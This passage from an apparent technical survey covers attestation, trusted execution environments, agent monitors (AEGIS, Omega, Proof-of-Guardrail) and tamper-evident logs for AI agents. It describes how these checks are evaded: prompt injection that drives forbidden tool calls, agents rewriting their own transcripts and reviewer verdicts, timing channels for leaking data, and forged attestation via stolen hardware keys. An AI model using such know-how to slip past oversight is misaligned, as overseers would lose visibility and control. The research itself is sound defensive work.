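3. The wrapper passes the user's message x through the guarded agent and gets a response r.
4. The TEE signs the measurement together with Hash(x, r).
5. The user compares the measurement with the public code, and the hash with the message and response.

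The signature therefore ties the guardrail to one particular response. In tests with OpenClaw on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, verification detected all 10 attempts with modified guardrail code, all 100 with an altered attestation and all 100 with an altered response. Running in the TEE slowed the guardrails and replies by 25–38%. Creating each proof took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The rented machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that can run OpenClaw, mainly because the TEE needs more memory.

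Jin and colleagues warn against treating the proof as evidence of safety. The content filter in their tests, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe examples. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can practise against it until harmful replies get through. The filter's model ran on an outside service, so users have to trust that service as well.

The unmeasured agent could also bypass the guardrail if it managed to run commands inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only prompts, which cannot execute. This suits a chatbot better than a coding agent, which would have to run the code it generates outside the TEE.

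#### AEGIS

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on shared scientific computing clusters. It is unrelated to the Aegis OS runtime. Each agent gets a profile, derived from its job, that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model propose one. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job number, so an attacker cannot replace it with one that allows more.

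eBPF programs on each machine record the agent's system calls. A collector sends signed evidence to a central verifier every second, and the verifier compares it with the profile. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the job down, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file that another soon reads, they may be passing stolen data, even if each agent's actions look harmless.

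AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in the study, which tested each kind three times on one machine. The median detection delay was about 500 milliseconds, because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. By the time they were detected, the attacks had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the kind. That is enough to leak a password or an access token, though it is tiny compared with a scientific dataset.

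In a separate simulation, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks with its list of known injection patterns turned off, which is the default. It raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions across six workflows, but even if the actions were independent, that result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action. The central verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's capacity. In stress tests that only opened or read files, the recording programs slowed opening by 24% and reading by 28%. The simulated overhead for mixed work with 500 agents was about 4%.

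The researchers acknowledge that AEGIS's effectiveness depends on its profiles. If a profile lets an agent update its memory file, AEGIS won't flag a harmful note written there as a violation. AEGIS also reacts after an action has happened, and it depends on the machine's kernel, the collector and the job scheduler being trustworthy.

Proof-of-Guardrail requires less trust in the developer than AEGIS does, because the developer cannot forge the proof without breaking the TEE or the measured program. AEGIS covers far more of what an agent does, but its evidence gives little assurance to an outsider who distrusts the cluster's operator. Neither system can establish that an action allowed by its rules was what the user wanted.

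### Logs that the agent cannot rewrite

When these checks fail to prevent harm, investigators need a reliable record. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible by chaining its entries together:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ || entryₙ)

Each hash in the log covers its own entry and the previous hash, which resembles the rule for updating a TPM register. If someone changes entry 200 in a log of 500, the hashes from 200 onwards no longer match. But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute those 301 hashes almost instantly. The chain therefore reveals such a rewrite only if another party holds a recent hash, or if the entries are signed with a key that the attacker cannot use.

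An agent should not write its own log, because an attacker who controls the agent can then change the log too. When Li and colleagues tested the three coding agents without approval checks, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI could not, but only because an unrelated filter blocked the command. Codex CLI also stored its AI reviewer's verdicts in a file that the agent could change. The researchers call for an append-only log, kept outside the agent, of every tool call and the input that caused it.

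AEGIS keeps a hash-chained log at its central verifier, away from the machines that run the agents. Spina and colleagues propose publishing attestation verdicts in a public append-only log. If a compromised reporting program then reports to the relying party that a machine passed when the log shows it failed, the mismatch exposes the program.

A good log is more useful for reconstructing an attack than for recognising one. Chen and colleagues identified the changed file and the program responsible in all 21 attacks they examined this way. In 12 of the 13 cases where the hostile text came from a file, they also traced the path from that file to the agent's write. The same path appeared in all 13 matching normal runs, because agents routinely read a document and then take notes. In the other eight attacks, the text arrived in a user's message or over the network, so the file records did not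 show its source.

Neither chaining nor signing exposes an entry that was false from the start. An attacker who takes over the kernel of a machine that AEGIS monitors cannot alter the entries already stored at the central verifier, but can supply false ones from then on.

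## Running agents in trusted execution environments

The web shop's rented server may pass every check described so far while its operator copies the GitHub token out of memory. An ordinary hypervisor can read and write all of its virtual machines' memory, and reading it doesn't change any measurement. The shop can prevent this by renting a confidential VM, a virtual machine that runs as a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.

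### How AMD SEV-SNP protects memory

AMD's current technology for trusted execution environments is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). *AMD SEV-SNP*, by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), explains its design. All three work at Confidential.ai, which develops software for machines that use the technology.

AMD's server chips contain a small separate processor, the Secure Processor, which runs its own firmware. When a confidential VM starts, the Secure Processor generates the VM's encryption key and loads it into the memory controller, the part of the chip that exchanges data with the memory modules. The GitHub token is readable inside the chip, where the agent uses it, but the controller encrypts it before sending it to memory. If the hypervisor reads the token's location in memory, it gets only ciphertext. Whenever the VM pauses, the hardware also encrypts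 the contents of the CPU's registers, which may hold part of the token.

Encryption keeps the token secret but does not prevent tampering. If the shop removes a site from the agent's egress list, the hypervisor could restore a saved copy of the encrypted memory that held the old list, and the proxy would allow the site again. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes three generations of AMD's protections. The first generation encrypted memory, the second also encrypted the registers, and the third, SEV-SNP, added protection against corrupted, replayed and rearranged memory.

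SEV-SNP does this with the Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory. Each entry records the page's owner, the address where it should appear to the owner, and whether the owner has accepted it. The owner can be the hypervisor, a virtual machine or the Secure Processor's firmware, according to *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026). Each entry takes 16 bytes, so the table uses 1/256 of the memory, about 6 GB on a server with 1.5 TB.

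The attack on the egress list would now go as follows:

1. The list is at address A in the confidential VM, and physical page X holds it. The table records the VM as the owner, A as the address, and the page as accepted.
2. The hypervisor tries to write the old list into X. The processor checks the table and blocks the write, because the page belongs to the VM.
3. The hypervisor assigns a different page, Y, to address A. The processor marks every newly assigned page as not accepted, and only the VM can change that.
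4. The proxy reads address A. The processor finds an unaccepted page there and raises an exception inside the VM.
5. The VM's kernel has already accepted a page at A, so the exception means that the hypervisor has swapped it. The kernel shuts the VM down.

The last step relies on the VM's own software. If its kernel accepted a second page at the same address, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages at any time.

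The VM still needs the hypervisor to reach disks and networks. It exchanges data with them through shared pages that neither the encryption nor the table protects. Software in the VM therefore has to encrypt its own files and network traffic and check whatever the hypervisor returns.

#### The launch measurement

The Secure Processor measures the VM's first pages as it loads them, using a rule similar to the one for TPM registers:

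new = H(old || H(page) || address || type || permissions)

The final value therefore also changes if anyone moves a page to a different address. The Secure Processor includes this value in a signed report, along with the firmware versions, the VM's security settings and 64 bytes that the VM supplies. Those bytes can carry a verifier's nonce or the hash of a public key, as the attestation procedures described earlier require.

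This measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential VMs in public clouds. The VM's owner can extend it to the kernel and other start-up components by adding a table of their hashes to the firmware, which then checks the components against the table. It still doesn't cover an agent image that the server downloads afterwards, so another measured program, such as a virtual TPM (a software version of the security chip), has to record that image.

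Measured boot only records what a machine starts, but SEV-SNP can also stop a launch. The owner signs the expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor ends the launch if the actual value differs. If the owner skips this optional step, a modified image can run, and the verifier discovers the change only when it examines the attestation report.

#### Barriers inside the VM

SEV-SNP also defines four privilege levels within a VM, numbered 0 to 3, with 0 the most powerful. The Reverse Map Table stores separate permissions for each level, so a small monitor at level 0 can block a kernel at level 2 from accessing its memory. Runtime checks like those in MITRE's framework could run in such a monitor, where an attacker who takes over the VM's kernel cannot alter them.

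Customers who rely on SEV-SNP have to trust AMD's chips, firmware and handling of its keys. They also have to trust whoever houses the server not to attack the hardware physically, and Asad and colleagues point out that this is usually the cloud company whose hypervisor the customers distrust.

### Intel TDX and Arm CCA

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also protect whole virtual machines from the hypervisor, but they use different components.

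| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What separates the VM from the hypervisor | The Reverse Map Table and the Secure Processor | A software module signed by Intel, which runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor | A small monitor in a separate "realm" part of the system, and a table that assigns each page to a part |
| Where the VM can record software loaded after launch | A virtual TPM, if the owner adds one | Built-in registers that the VM can extend | Built-in registers that the VM can extend |

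Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) survey confidential computing for agents in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. They consider TDX and SEV-SNP suitable for similar cloud services. Compared with SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting selected parts of a program, they find TDX more practical for whole agents but weaker at separating an agent's parts from one another.

A research system called CAEC lets two of CCA's confidential VMs, called realms, share protected memory after they have attested each other. Sharing one language model between them reduced total memory use by 17–28%. SEV-SNP cannot do the same without hardware changes, because each VM has its own encryption key. But CCA is newer, and most of its uses for agents are still research prototypes.

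### Extending the protection to a GPU

If the shop runs its own language model, the confidential VM sends the agent's prompts to a GPU. The GPU can compute only on decrypted data, so the protected system has to include it.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied how NVIDIA does this on its H100 GPU, together with an AMD confidential VM. Much of NVIDIA's system is closed, so they pieced its workings together from experiments, open-source drivers and patents:

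1. The GPU starts firmware signed by NVIDIA and enters a confidential mode, in which a firewall restricts the host's access to its control registers.
2. NVIDIA's driver in the confidential VM and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU produces an attestation report. The signing key derives from an identity that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture.
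4. After checking the report, the VM encrypts the prompt and puts it in a buffer outside its protected memory. The GPU fetches the prompt, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region of its own memory.
5. The GPU encrypts the results and returns them through a similar buffer.

Data is encrypted while it travels between the processor and the GPU, but it is decrypted when it reaches the GPU's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) describes this memory as access-controlled but unencrypted, both on the H100 and on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100 but claims that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory. This claim was hard to test because no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. *CloakLM* is more recent and argues that encryption would slow down every memory access, but the disagreement remains unresolved. It matters mainly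 if an attacker can physically probe the GPU's memory, an attack that NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

A model too large for one GPU also sends data between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100's direct links between GPUs are unprotected, so this data has to take a slower route through the host. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt their direct links.

#### What a confidential GPU costs

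*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown from confidential computing by running the same models with and without it on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. When serving a model, well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their throughput and unmodified software lost 30–40%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in a low figure, but they describe the configurations in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

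Most of the avoidable slowdown came from the commands the processor sends to the GPU, which each took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a simplified test, generating one piece of text needed 181 commands, and the time rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. The command delays accounted for about 2.2 of the 3.7 extra milliseconds. Recording all the commands and sending them as one bundle reduced the slowdown to 4%.

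Their best figures may not apply to agents. They found high losses when a model read a long prompt and wrote a short reply. Agents often work this way, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step and may receive only a brief tool call. Storing the results of earlier processing would help, because the model would then have less text to read each time.

### Omega

The simplest way to protect several agents is to give each one its own confidential VM. Bodea and colleagues list three drawbacks: a server with SEV-SNP supports only about 500 confidential VMs, each one starts slowly, and everything inside a VM runs at the same privilege level by default. Their system, Omega, presented in December 2025, runs many agents inside one confidential VM and separates them from each other.

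Omega uses three of SEV-SNP's privilege levels:

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted monitor | Measures the software that starts and controls the permissions of the other levels |
| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Manages storage, network access and the GPU, starts agents and enforces policies |
| 2 | Agents and the language model | Carry out the users' tasks |

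Each agent has its own memory at level 2 and no direct access to the network or disk. The platform protects agents from each other by controlling which pages each one can address, and the hardware levels protect the platform from the agents.

#### The policy engine

Suppose the web shop's agent tries to propose a code change. It cannot contact GitHub itself, so it passes the tool call to the orchestrator, whose policy engine checks the call's server, function and arguments. The shop could allow proposals to one repository, limit the agent to one proposal per task, and require a person's approval for any email. If the call satisfies the policy, the orchestrator forwards it. Otherwise the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

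The engine runs at level 1, outside the agent, so a prompt injection that takes over the agent can change which calls it requests but cannot edit the policy or skip the check. The orchestrator also records each call and decision in a tamper-evident log.

In tests of five kinds of attack, hostile instructions led a model to make a forbidden tool call in 90–100% of attempts. Omega's policies blocked all of these calls, although for one kind of attack this depended on a person refusing permission. The researchers used simulated tools and wrote a suitable policy for each attack. The tests therefore show that Omega can enforce a good policy, but not whether users would write one before they knew the attack.

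Blocking an attack also didn't fully restore the agent's usefulness. The same model chose the right tool call for 99% of tasks without hostile text and 71% with it. Turning on the policy engine raised the second figure to 81%, because error messages helped the model correct its plan. With a much smaller model, hostile text reduced the figure from 76% to 18%, and the policy engine raised it only to 27%. Checking a call took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a reply from the larger model.

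#### Differential attestation

Users want evidence about the particular agent and model that produced a result. Measuring the whole system again for every task would be slow, so Omega measures only what has changed. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation:

1. The Secure Processor measures the trusted monitor when the confidential VM starts. The monitor then measures the firmware and the platform, and stops the start-up if either differs from its reference value.
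2. The platform checks the GPU's attestation report and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU.
3. A new user sends a nonce. The Secure Processor signs a report that covers the monitor's measurement, the nonce, the GPU's report and a public key for the user's connection to Omega.
4. When an agent runs for the first time, Omega measures its code, its model and the agent provider's policy. It keeps these hashes in protected memory.
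5. After each task, Omega measures only the user's request, the user's policy and the result. It combines the new hashes with the stored ones and sends the user a report.

If the shop runs the same agent on 100 bug reports, Omega measures the model once and the request and result of each run. The user accepts the stored hashes because the platform that computed them passed the check in the third step. Like any start-up measurement, these hashes would not reveal a later change in memory.

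Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically, to prove that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works and that the connection to the store of agents and models is secure. It covers the protocol but not the code in the trusted computing base, which includes a Linux system and an orchestrator written in Python.

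### Omega's measured performance

The researchers tested Omega on a server with two AMD EPYC processors, 1.5 TB of memory and an NVIDIA H100. The prototype did not isolate the three privilege levels from each other, and the tests ran without trusted boot, in which the monitor checks each component as it starts. Both protections are central to the design. The results therefore provide no evidence that they work, and the measured times leave out most of the time they would add.

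The researchers estimate that one switch between levels takes about 0.01 milliseconds. An agent needs so few switches that they would add less than half a millisecond to a ten-turn task. They put the total switching time at 0.005–0.03% of a task's time. Trusted boot and managing page permissions would add more.

For tasks on simulated websites, the team compared Omega with running each agent in its own container, ordinary VM or confidential VM. Omega's time per turn (a task's total time divided by its number of turns) was 5–20% lower than with separate confidential VMs. On average, it was 7% higher than with ordinary VMs and 36% higher than with containers, but the ordinary VMs and containers used the GPU without confidential mode. Omega's times exclude the time spent on measurements for attestation.

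Much of the advantage over separate confidential VMs comes from a faster start, so it shrinks as tasks take more turns. A confidential VM took 18.1 seconds to boot, which adds 3.6 seconds per turn to a 5-turn task but 0.6 seconds per turn to a 31-turn task, the longest in the tests.

In a test with idle agents, Omega used about a tenth as much memory as separate confidential VMs and only 1.5 GiB more than containers.

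#### The cold start

A new agent in its own confidential VM has to wait for the VM to boot and for attestation to finish. Bodea and colleagues measured 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. If all these steps run one after another, the cold start takes

18.1 + 8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 = 43.6 seconds.

Starting an agent in a running Omega system is 181 times as fast as booting a confidential VM, so it takes about 0.1 seconds. The following totals combine this figure with the attestation times and assume that Omega can reuse every measurement it has already made:

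| Situation | Start | Platform | Model | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New confidential VM, no stored measurements | 18.1 s | 8.3 s | 15.6 s | 1.6 s | 43.6 s |
| New confidential VM, model already measured | 18.1 s | 8.3 s | – | 1.6 s | 28.0 s |
| Omega running, new model and new agent | 0.1 s | – | 15.6 s | 1.6 s | 17.3 s |
| Omega running, known model and new agent | 0.1 s | – | – | 1.6 s | 1.7 s |
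| Omega running, known model and known agent | 0.1 s | – | – | – | 0.1 s |

Measuring the input and output adds about 0.2 seconds to each task. Storing only the model's measurement still leaves 28 seconds, so most of the improvement requires a confidential VM that is already running. A warm pool of separate confidential VMs could also keep one ready.

Adding one cold start of 43.6 seconds to the earlier example of a five-minute session with 40 tool calls would make startup 13% of the total time. Starting a new confidential VM for every tool call would raise that to 85%, if nothing could be reused. Starting a new agent in a running Omega system with a known model would take up 0.6%.

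The totals are rough because the boot and attestation times come from separate tests, and the boot tests left out trusted boot. They also depend on the model's size, since larger models take longer to hash, and the tests on simulated websites used a small model with 8 billion parameters. The saving also brings a security risk, because all the agents in one Omega system depend on the same platform. An attacker who takes over that platform reaches all of them, whereas separate confidential VMs would confine the attacker to one VM.

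### What a TEE leaves open

Even with all its planned barriers, Omega would not stop hostile instructions in a bug report from reaching the web shop's agent. If those instructions led the agent to propose a harmful change to the one repository where it may propose changes, the policy engine would allow the proposal, because the call would use a permitted server, function and arguments. A person would still have to review the code.

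Prompts also lose their protection when they leave the TEE for a remote model or tool, unless that model or tool also runs in a TEE that its provider's staff cannot access. Even an attested tool server may return false or hostile text. Forough and colleagues note that a model tampered with before Omega measures it still passes attestation, because its hash matches the file the user chose.

The operator can still deny the confidential VM resources or delay its attestation. The operator may also be able to restore an old copy of its stored data, so that the agent loses a recent correction. The Reverse Map Table prevents such replays in RAM but does not cover disks. Omega therefore encrypts each entry in an agent's long-term memory and adds a number from a protected counter, which reveals the replay if the operator supplies an older entry.

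Even when all content is encrypted, outsiders can learn something from the pattern of activity. Forough and colleagues give examples such as which tool an agent called, how often it searched a database and when it delegated work to another agent. For the shop, a burst of traffic to its payment service just after a bug report could reveal where the bug is.

### Which parts of an agent current systems protect

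Forough and colleagues compared seven research systems. TEESlice, CMIF and TEECHAT protect single exchanges with a language model. Omega and AttestMCP protect agents that use tools, and AttestMCP does so by adding attestation to the MCP standard. For groups of agents, CAEC provides the shared memory described above, and BlockA2A adds an audit log on a blockchain.

| What needs protection | Direct protection | Partial protection |
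|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of prompts and other inputs | CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega | TEESlice |
| Secrecy of the model | TEESlice, TEECHAT, Omega | CMIF |
| Correct execution | TEECHAT, Omega | TEESlice, CMIF |
| Secrecy of the agent's memory | CAEC | TEESlice, CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega |
| Tool calls, against alteration | Omega, AttestMCP | None |
| Identity of a message's sender | Omega, AttestMCP | CAEC, BlockA2A |
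| Record of where a result came from | AttestMCP, BlockA2A | Omega, CAEC |
| Freshness of messages and evidence | None | Omega, AttestMCP, CAEC, BlockA2A |
| Resistance to side channels | None | CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega |

Omega appears in every row, but the ratings assess designs, not tested products. The survey counts a goal as covered if a paper provides a mechanism for it, and Omega's prototype did not yet have the privilege levels that protect its policy engine. The survey also cites Omega's tests as evidence that attackers can easily impersonate tool servers without attestation, but Bodea and colleagues left such attacks out of those tests, reasoning that Omega's design prevents them.

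Most of the evidence concerns single exchanges with a model, because researchers have worked on those for longer. Agents' long-term memory has much weaker protection. Agents often keep it in a vector store, a database that finds passages with a similar meaning. Forough and colleagues report that no deployed framework protects these stores with a TEE. A suitable design would have to check who may read each passage and prove that the results are current, without revealing the rest of the database.

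Chains of agents are another unsolved problem. Suppose the shop's agent verifies a specialist agent at another company, which then verifies a tool server. The shop has no direct evidence about the tool server, and current TEEs have no built-in way to combine the two checks into one the shop can rely on. Omega avoids this problem for agents inside one confidential VM because the same platform measures all of them. Across companies, the shop could ask for evidence from every machine in the chain. That would identify the software at each step but not prove that the final request still matched what the shop asked its own agent to do.

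## The limits of hardware evidence

When the web shop accepts an attestation report from its rented server, it still has to trust AMD's chip, signing keys and firmware, and whoever houses the machine. A failure in any of these can make a false report look genuine. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

### What one stolen key is worth

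Suppose an attacker buys a server with the right processor and extracts its attestation key. He then connects an ordinary, unprotected machine to the shop:

1. The shop's verifier sends a nonce.
2. The attacker writes a report that contains the nonce, the approved measurements and a hash of his own public key. He signs it with the stolen key.
3. The verifier finds a genuine signature, a valid manufacturer's certificate, a fresh nonce and the right hashes.
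4. The token service encrypts the GitHub token with the attacker's public key and sends it to him.

Channel binding, which stops the relay attacks described earlier, does not help here, because the attacker can sign whatever binding value the connection requires.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) forged such reports with Intel hardware. They attacked a fully updated machine and extracted a key that certifies attestation keys. They could then sign reports for both of Intel's TEEs, SGX and TDX, while the software ran without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with evidence from a GPU in a different computer. An agent could therefore send its prompts to an unprotected model even after the processor and GPU checks had both succeeded.

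A stolen key does more damage when many machines share a secret. The Secret network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in SGX, gives all its validators the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one validator's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's contracts. A company whose agents all decrypt their memory with one key would face the same risk.

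### Attacks since 2024

Chuang and colleagues built equipment for physical attacks on server memory from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. The table lists the main recent attacks.

| Attack | Processors | Access needed | Equipment | What was lost | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD with SEV-SNP | A memory module's configuration chip | $10 | Protection of encrypted memory | A check at start-up, which appears in the attestation report |
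| WireTap (2025) | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon | Physical | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon, and AMD with SEV-SNP | Brief physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Protection of encrypted memory, including SGX attestation keys | Out of scope for both |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD Zen 5 EPYC | Physical, and control of the host's kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel's certification key, and signing keys inside an AMD confidential VM | Out of scope for both |
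| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software and stored firmware | None | The chip's root attestation secret | A notice on the first flaw, no action on the second |

Not all of the physical attacks require opening the server. SecurityWeek says BadRAM needs physical access to the memory module's configuration chip, but Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) quotes the researchers as warning that administrator rights are enough if the manufacturer left that chip unlocked. TEE.fail takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

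The 2026 attack needs no physical access at all. It defeats a mechanism that AMD designed to keep old, flawed firmware from posing as new firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that each chip has a secret root seed *s*, and that firmware of version *v* receives only a value derived from it. For one layer of firmware, in simplified form:

k(v) = H(H(...H(s)...)), with 255 − v applications of H

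Version 10 receives the seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives it hashed 244 times. An attacker who takes over version 10 can hash its value once more to get the value for version 9, but cannot reverse a hash to get the value for version 11. The attestation key depends on this value, so old firmware should be unable to sign as a newer version.

Shen and Qin extracted *s* itself from Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. Anyone with the seed can compute the value for every version, including unreleased ones, so an update cannot restore trust in that chip. AMD told them that it saw no need for action on the second flaw, because an attacker must first exploit MilanLaunchy, which uses a flaw disclosed in 2021. This reply is weak because the first flaw lies in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, and the researchers exploited both. The attack also falls within SEV-SNP's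 own threat model, which assumes a hostile host. A cautious verifier can refuse reports from Milan processors.

### What encrypted activity reveals

An operator can also learn about an agent without breaking encryption. The hypervisor schedules the confidential VM, assigns its memory pages and delivers its interrupts, so it can time the VM's operations and often detect which pages the VM uses. The VM also shares caches and other parts of the processor with outside software. Asad and colleagues say that AMD has made such side-channel attacks harder but has not eliminated them.

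Which data a program reads can be as revealing as the data itself. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an attack on SGX in which a device on the memory bus exposed the addresses being accessed, even though the memory contents were encrypted. According to *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021), the attackers recovered the English words that a user looked up in a protected dictionary program. An agent that looks up one customer in a large table may leave similar traces.

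Encrypted memory can also leak information, because current server TEEs always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext. An observer who sees the ciphertext can therefore tell when a value returns. AMD's newer chips hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but Chuang and colleagues observed it on the memory bus and extracted signing keys from a confidential VM.

Agents add a pattern that is easier to observe, because each tool call usually sends a message to a service. The operator carries these messages and can see their destinations, sizes and times even when TLS encrypts the contents. Suppose the web shop's agent also handles refunds and staff leave:

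| What the operator observes | What the agent is probably doing |
|---|---|
| A message from the mail server, a large download from GitHub, three minutes of heavy processor use, a small upload to GitHub | Fixing a reported bug |
| A message from the mail server, two short exchanges with the payment service, a reply | Refunding a customer |
| A message from the mail server, one exchange with the staff database, one with the calendar | Recording an employee's leave |

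Six calls, each to one of five services, can form 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences. Most would never occur in practice, but an observer needs far fewer to tell 50 kinds of task apart. The observer could also infer from repeated observations when a particular employee is ill.

The shop could pad every message to the same size and send all of them through a relay outside the operator's network. Hiding the timing would add more overhead. If the agent can send messages only at fixed five-second intervals, each call waits 2.5 seconds on average, which adds 100 seconds to the earlier five-minute session with 40 calls. The agent would also have to send dummy messages in unused slots, and the operator would still see how busy the processor is. Forough and colleagues list leakage during text generation as another open problem.

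A compromised agent could also use these signals to pass data to a cooperating host. Airlock reduces the opportunities by keeping the host out of exchanges between the agent's VM and the supervisor's VM, but Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still encode data in the timing of its remaining contacts with the host. Airlock's protected connections also carried 51–70% less data per second than ordinary connections inside a single VM.

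### Old state that is still genuine

Suppose the agent's saved memory includes the line "May refund up to £200 without asking". After a fraud, the shop revokes this permission, and the agent saves a new version without the line. The server's operator, who has kept a copy of the old disk, then restarts the confidential VM from that copy.

Every check described so far succeeds. The software is the approved version, the nonce is fresh, and the old memory decrypts correctly because the agent wrote it. But the agent no longer has a record of the revocation. Engineers call this a rollback attack. Like SEV-SNP, Arm's CCA does not by itself protect stored data from this attack, as Abdollahi and colleagues note.

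A monotonic counter, which can increase but never decrease, exposes the old copy:

1. The counter stands at 7, and the saved memory with the refund permission carries the number 7.
2. When the shop revokes the permission, the agent advances the counter to 8.
3. The agent saves its new memory with the number 8, under encryption that reveals any alteration.
4. The operator restores the old disk. The agent reads 7 from the disk and 8 from the counter, and refuses to start.

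The operator must not be able to reset the counter, so it cannot be an ordinary file on the same disk. A security chip can hold it, or the shop can run a small counter service on its own premises. If the server crashes between the second and third steps, the agent will also refuse its old memory even though nobody tampered with it, and somebody at the shop has to step in. The counter cannot restore a lost version, so an operator who deletes version 8 can keep the agent from working.

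Two copies of the agent could also start from version 8, since the version number would be correct for both, so the shop should allow only one to run at a time. A simpler safeguard for permissions is to have the payment service enforce the limit, so that it refuses the refund whatever the agent's memory contains.

### Can updates and revocation repair the damage?

Updates fix software flaws and some hardware flaws. AMD, for example, responded to BadRAM with a firmware check that runs when the server starts. But KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind much of this research, reports that Battering RAM bypasses the fixes made after BadRAM. Intel recommends a memory-integrity mode on its newer Xeons as additional protection against such attacks, but that mode does not stop an attacker from observing ciphertext, as TEE.fail did on a 5th-generation Xeon.

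Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Today's chips will therefore stay vulnerable. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write but protected at most 512 MB. For the server version, which supports up to 1 TB, Intel introduced the weakness by dropping this variation, along with protection against replay by someone with access to the memory bus. Future chips need a way to encrypt large memories without repeating ciphertexts.

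Revocation helps only after somebody notices that a key was stolen. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM can leave no trace, and the machine that Chuang and colleagues compromised still had Intel's best security status. Manufacturers may take time to revoke a key after a report, so Sakurai considers it faster for owners to revoke their own TEE Anchor certificates. An attacker whose stolen key is revoked can buy another chip and extract its key, and a verifier that accepts every genuine processor will trust the new key until it is revoked too.

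### Does it help to know who guards the machine?

A list of approved machines limits what an attacker can do with a stolen key. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from, so a report forged with a key from the attacker's own server identifies that server's chip. A verifier that accepts only listed chips will reject the report. This protection is the strongest argument for custody certificates such as Sakurai's TEE Anchor, but the certificates do not help if the attacker steals a key from a machine on the list.

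Other designs require more evidence of custody. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, in which the confidential VM's report authenticates a TPM on the host and the cloud provider certifies that the TPM is its own. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public registry that links chips to physical locations. Its members inspect machines in person and vote on new entries, so the verifier does not depend on one organisation's word. Sakurai considers this costly and prefers that each organisation certify its own machines. His approach is enough when the verifier trusts that organisation. When there is no such trust, the Alliance's inspections provide evidence that is independent of the owner.

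### Do several roots of trust help?

The data-centre scheme adds a second root of trust so that an attacker has to defeat the TPM as well as the processor. A second root helps only if the verifier requires evidence from both roots and that evidence shows they are in the same machine. NVIDIA's GPU has its own root, but Chuang and colleagues could use GPU evidence from another computer. If a verifier accepts either an Intel or an AMD report, the attacker can choose the weaker of the two.

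Two roots of trust in one server also depend on the same physical security. Machines from different manufacturers in different companies' data centres are more independent. An operator could split a signing key between two such machines so that neither can sign alone, and an attacker would have to compromise both. An agent's prompts and files can't be protected this way, because they have to be readable wherever the model processes them, and one compromised machine there is enough to reveal them.

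### When physical attack can be left out

Intel and AMD argue that these attacks did not break any security guarantee they had made. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* also treats attacks like Battering RAM as out of scope. Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that this exclusion was correct.

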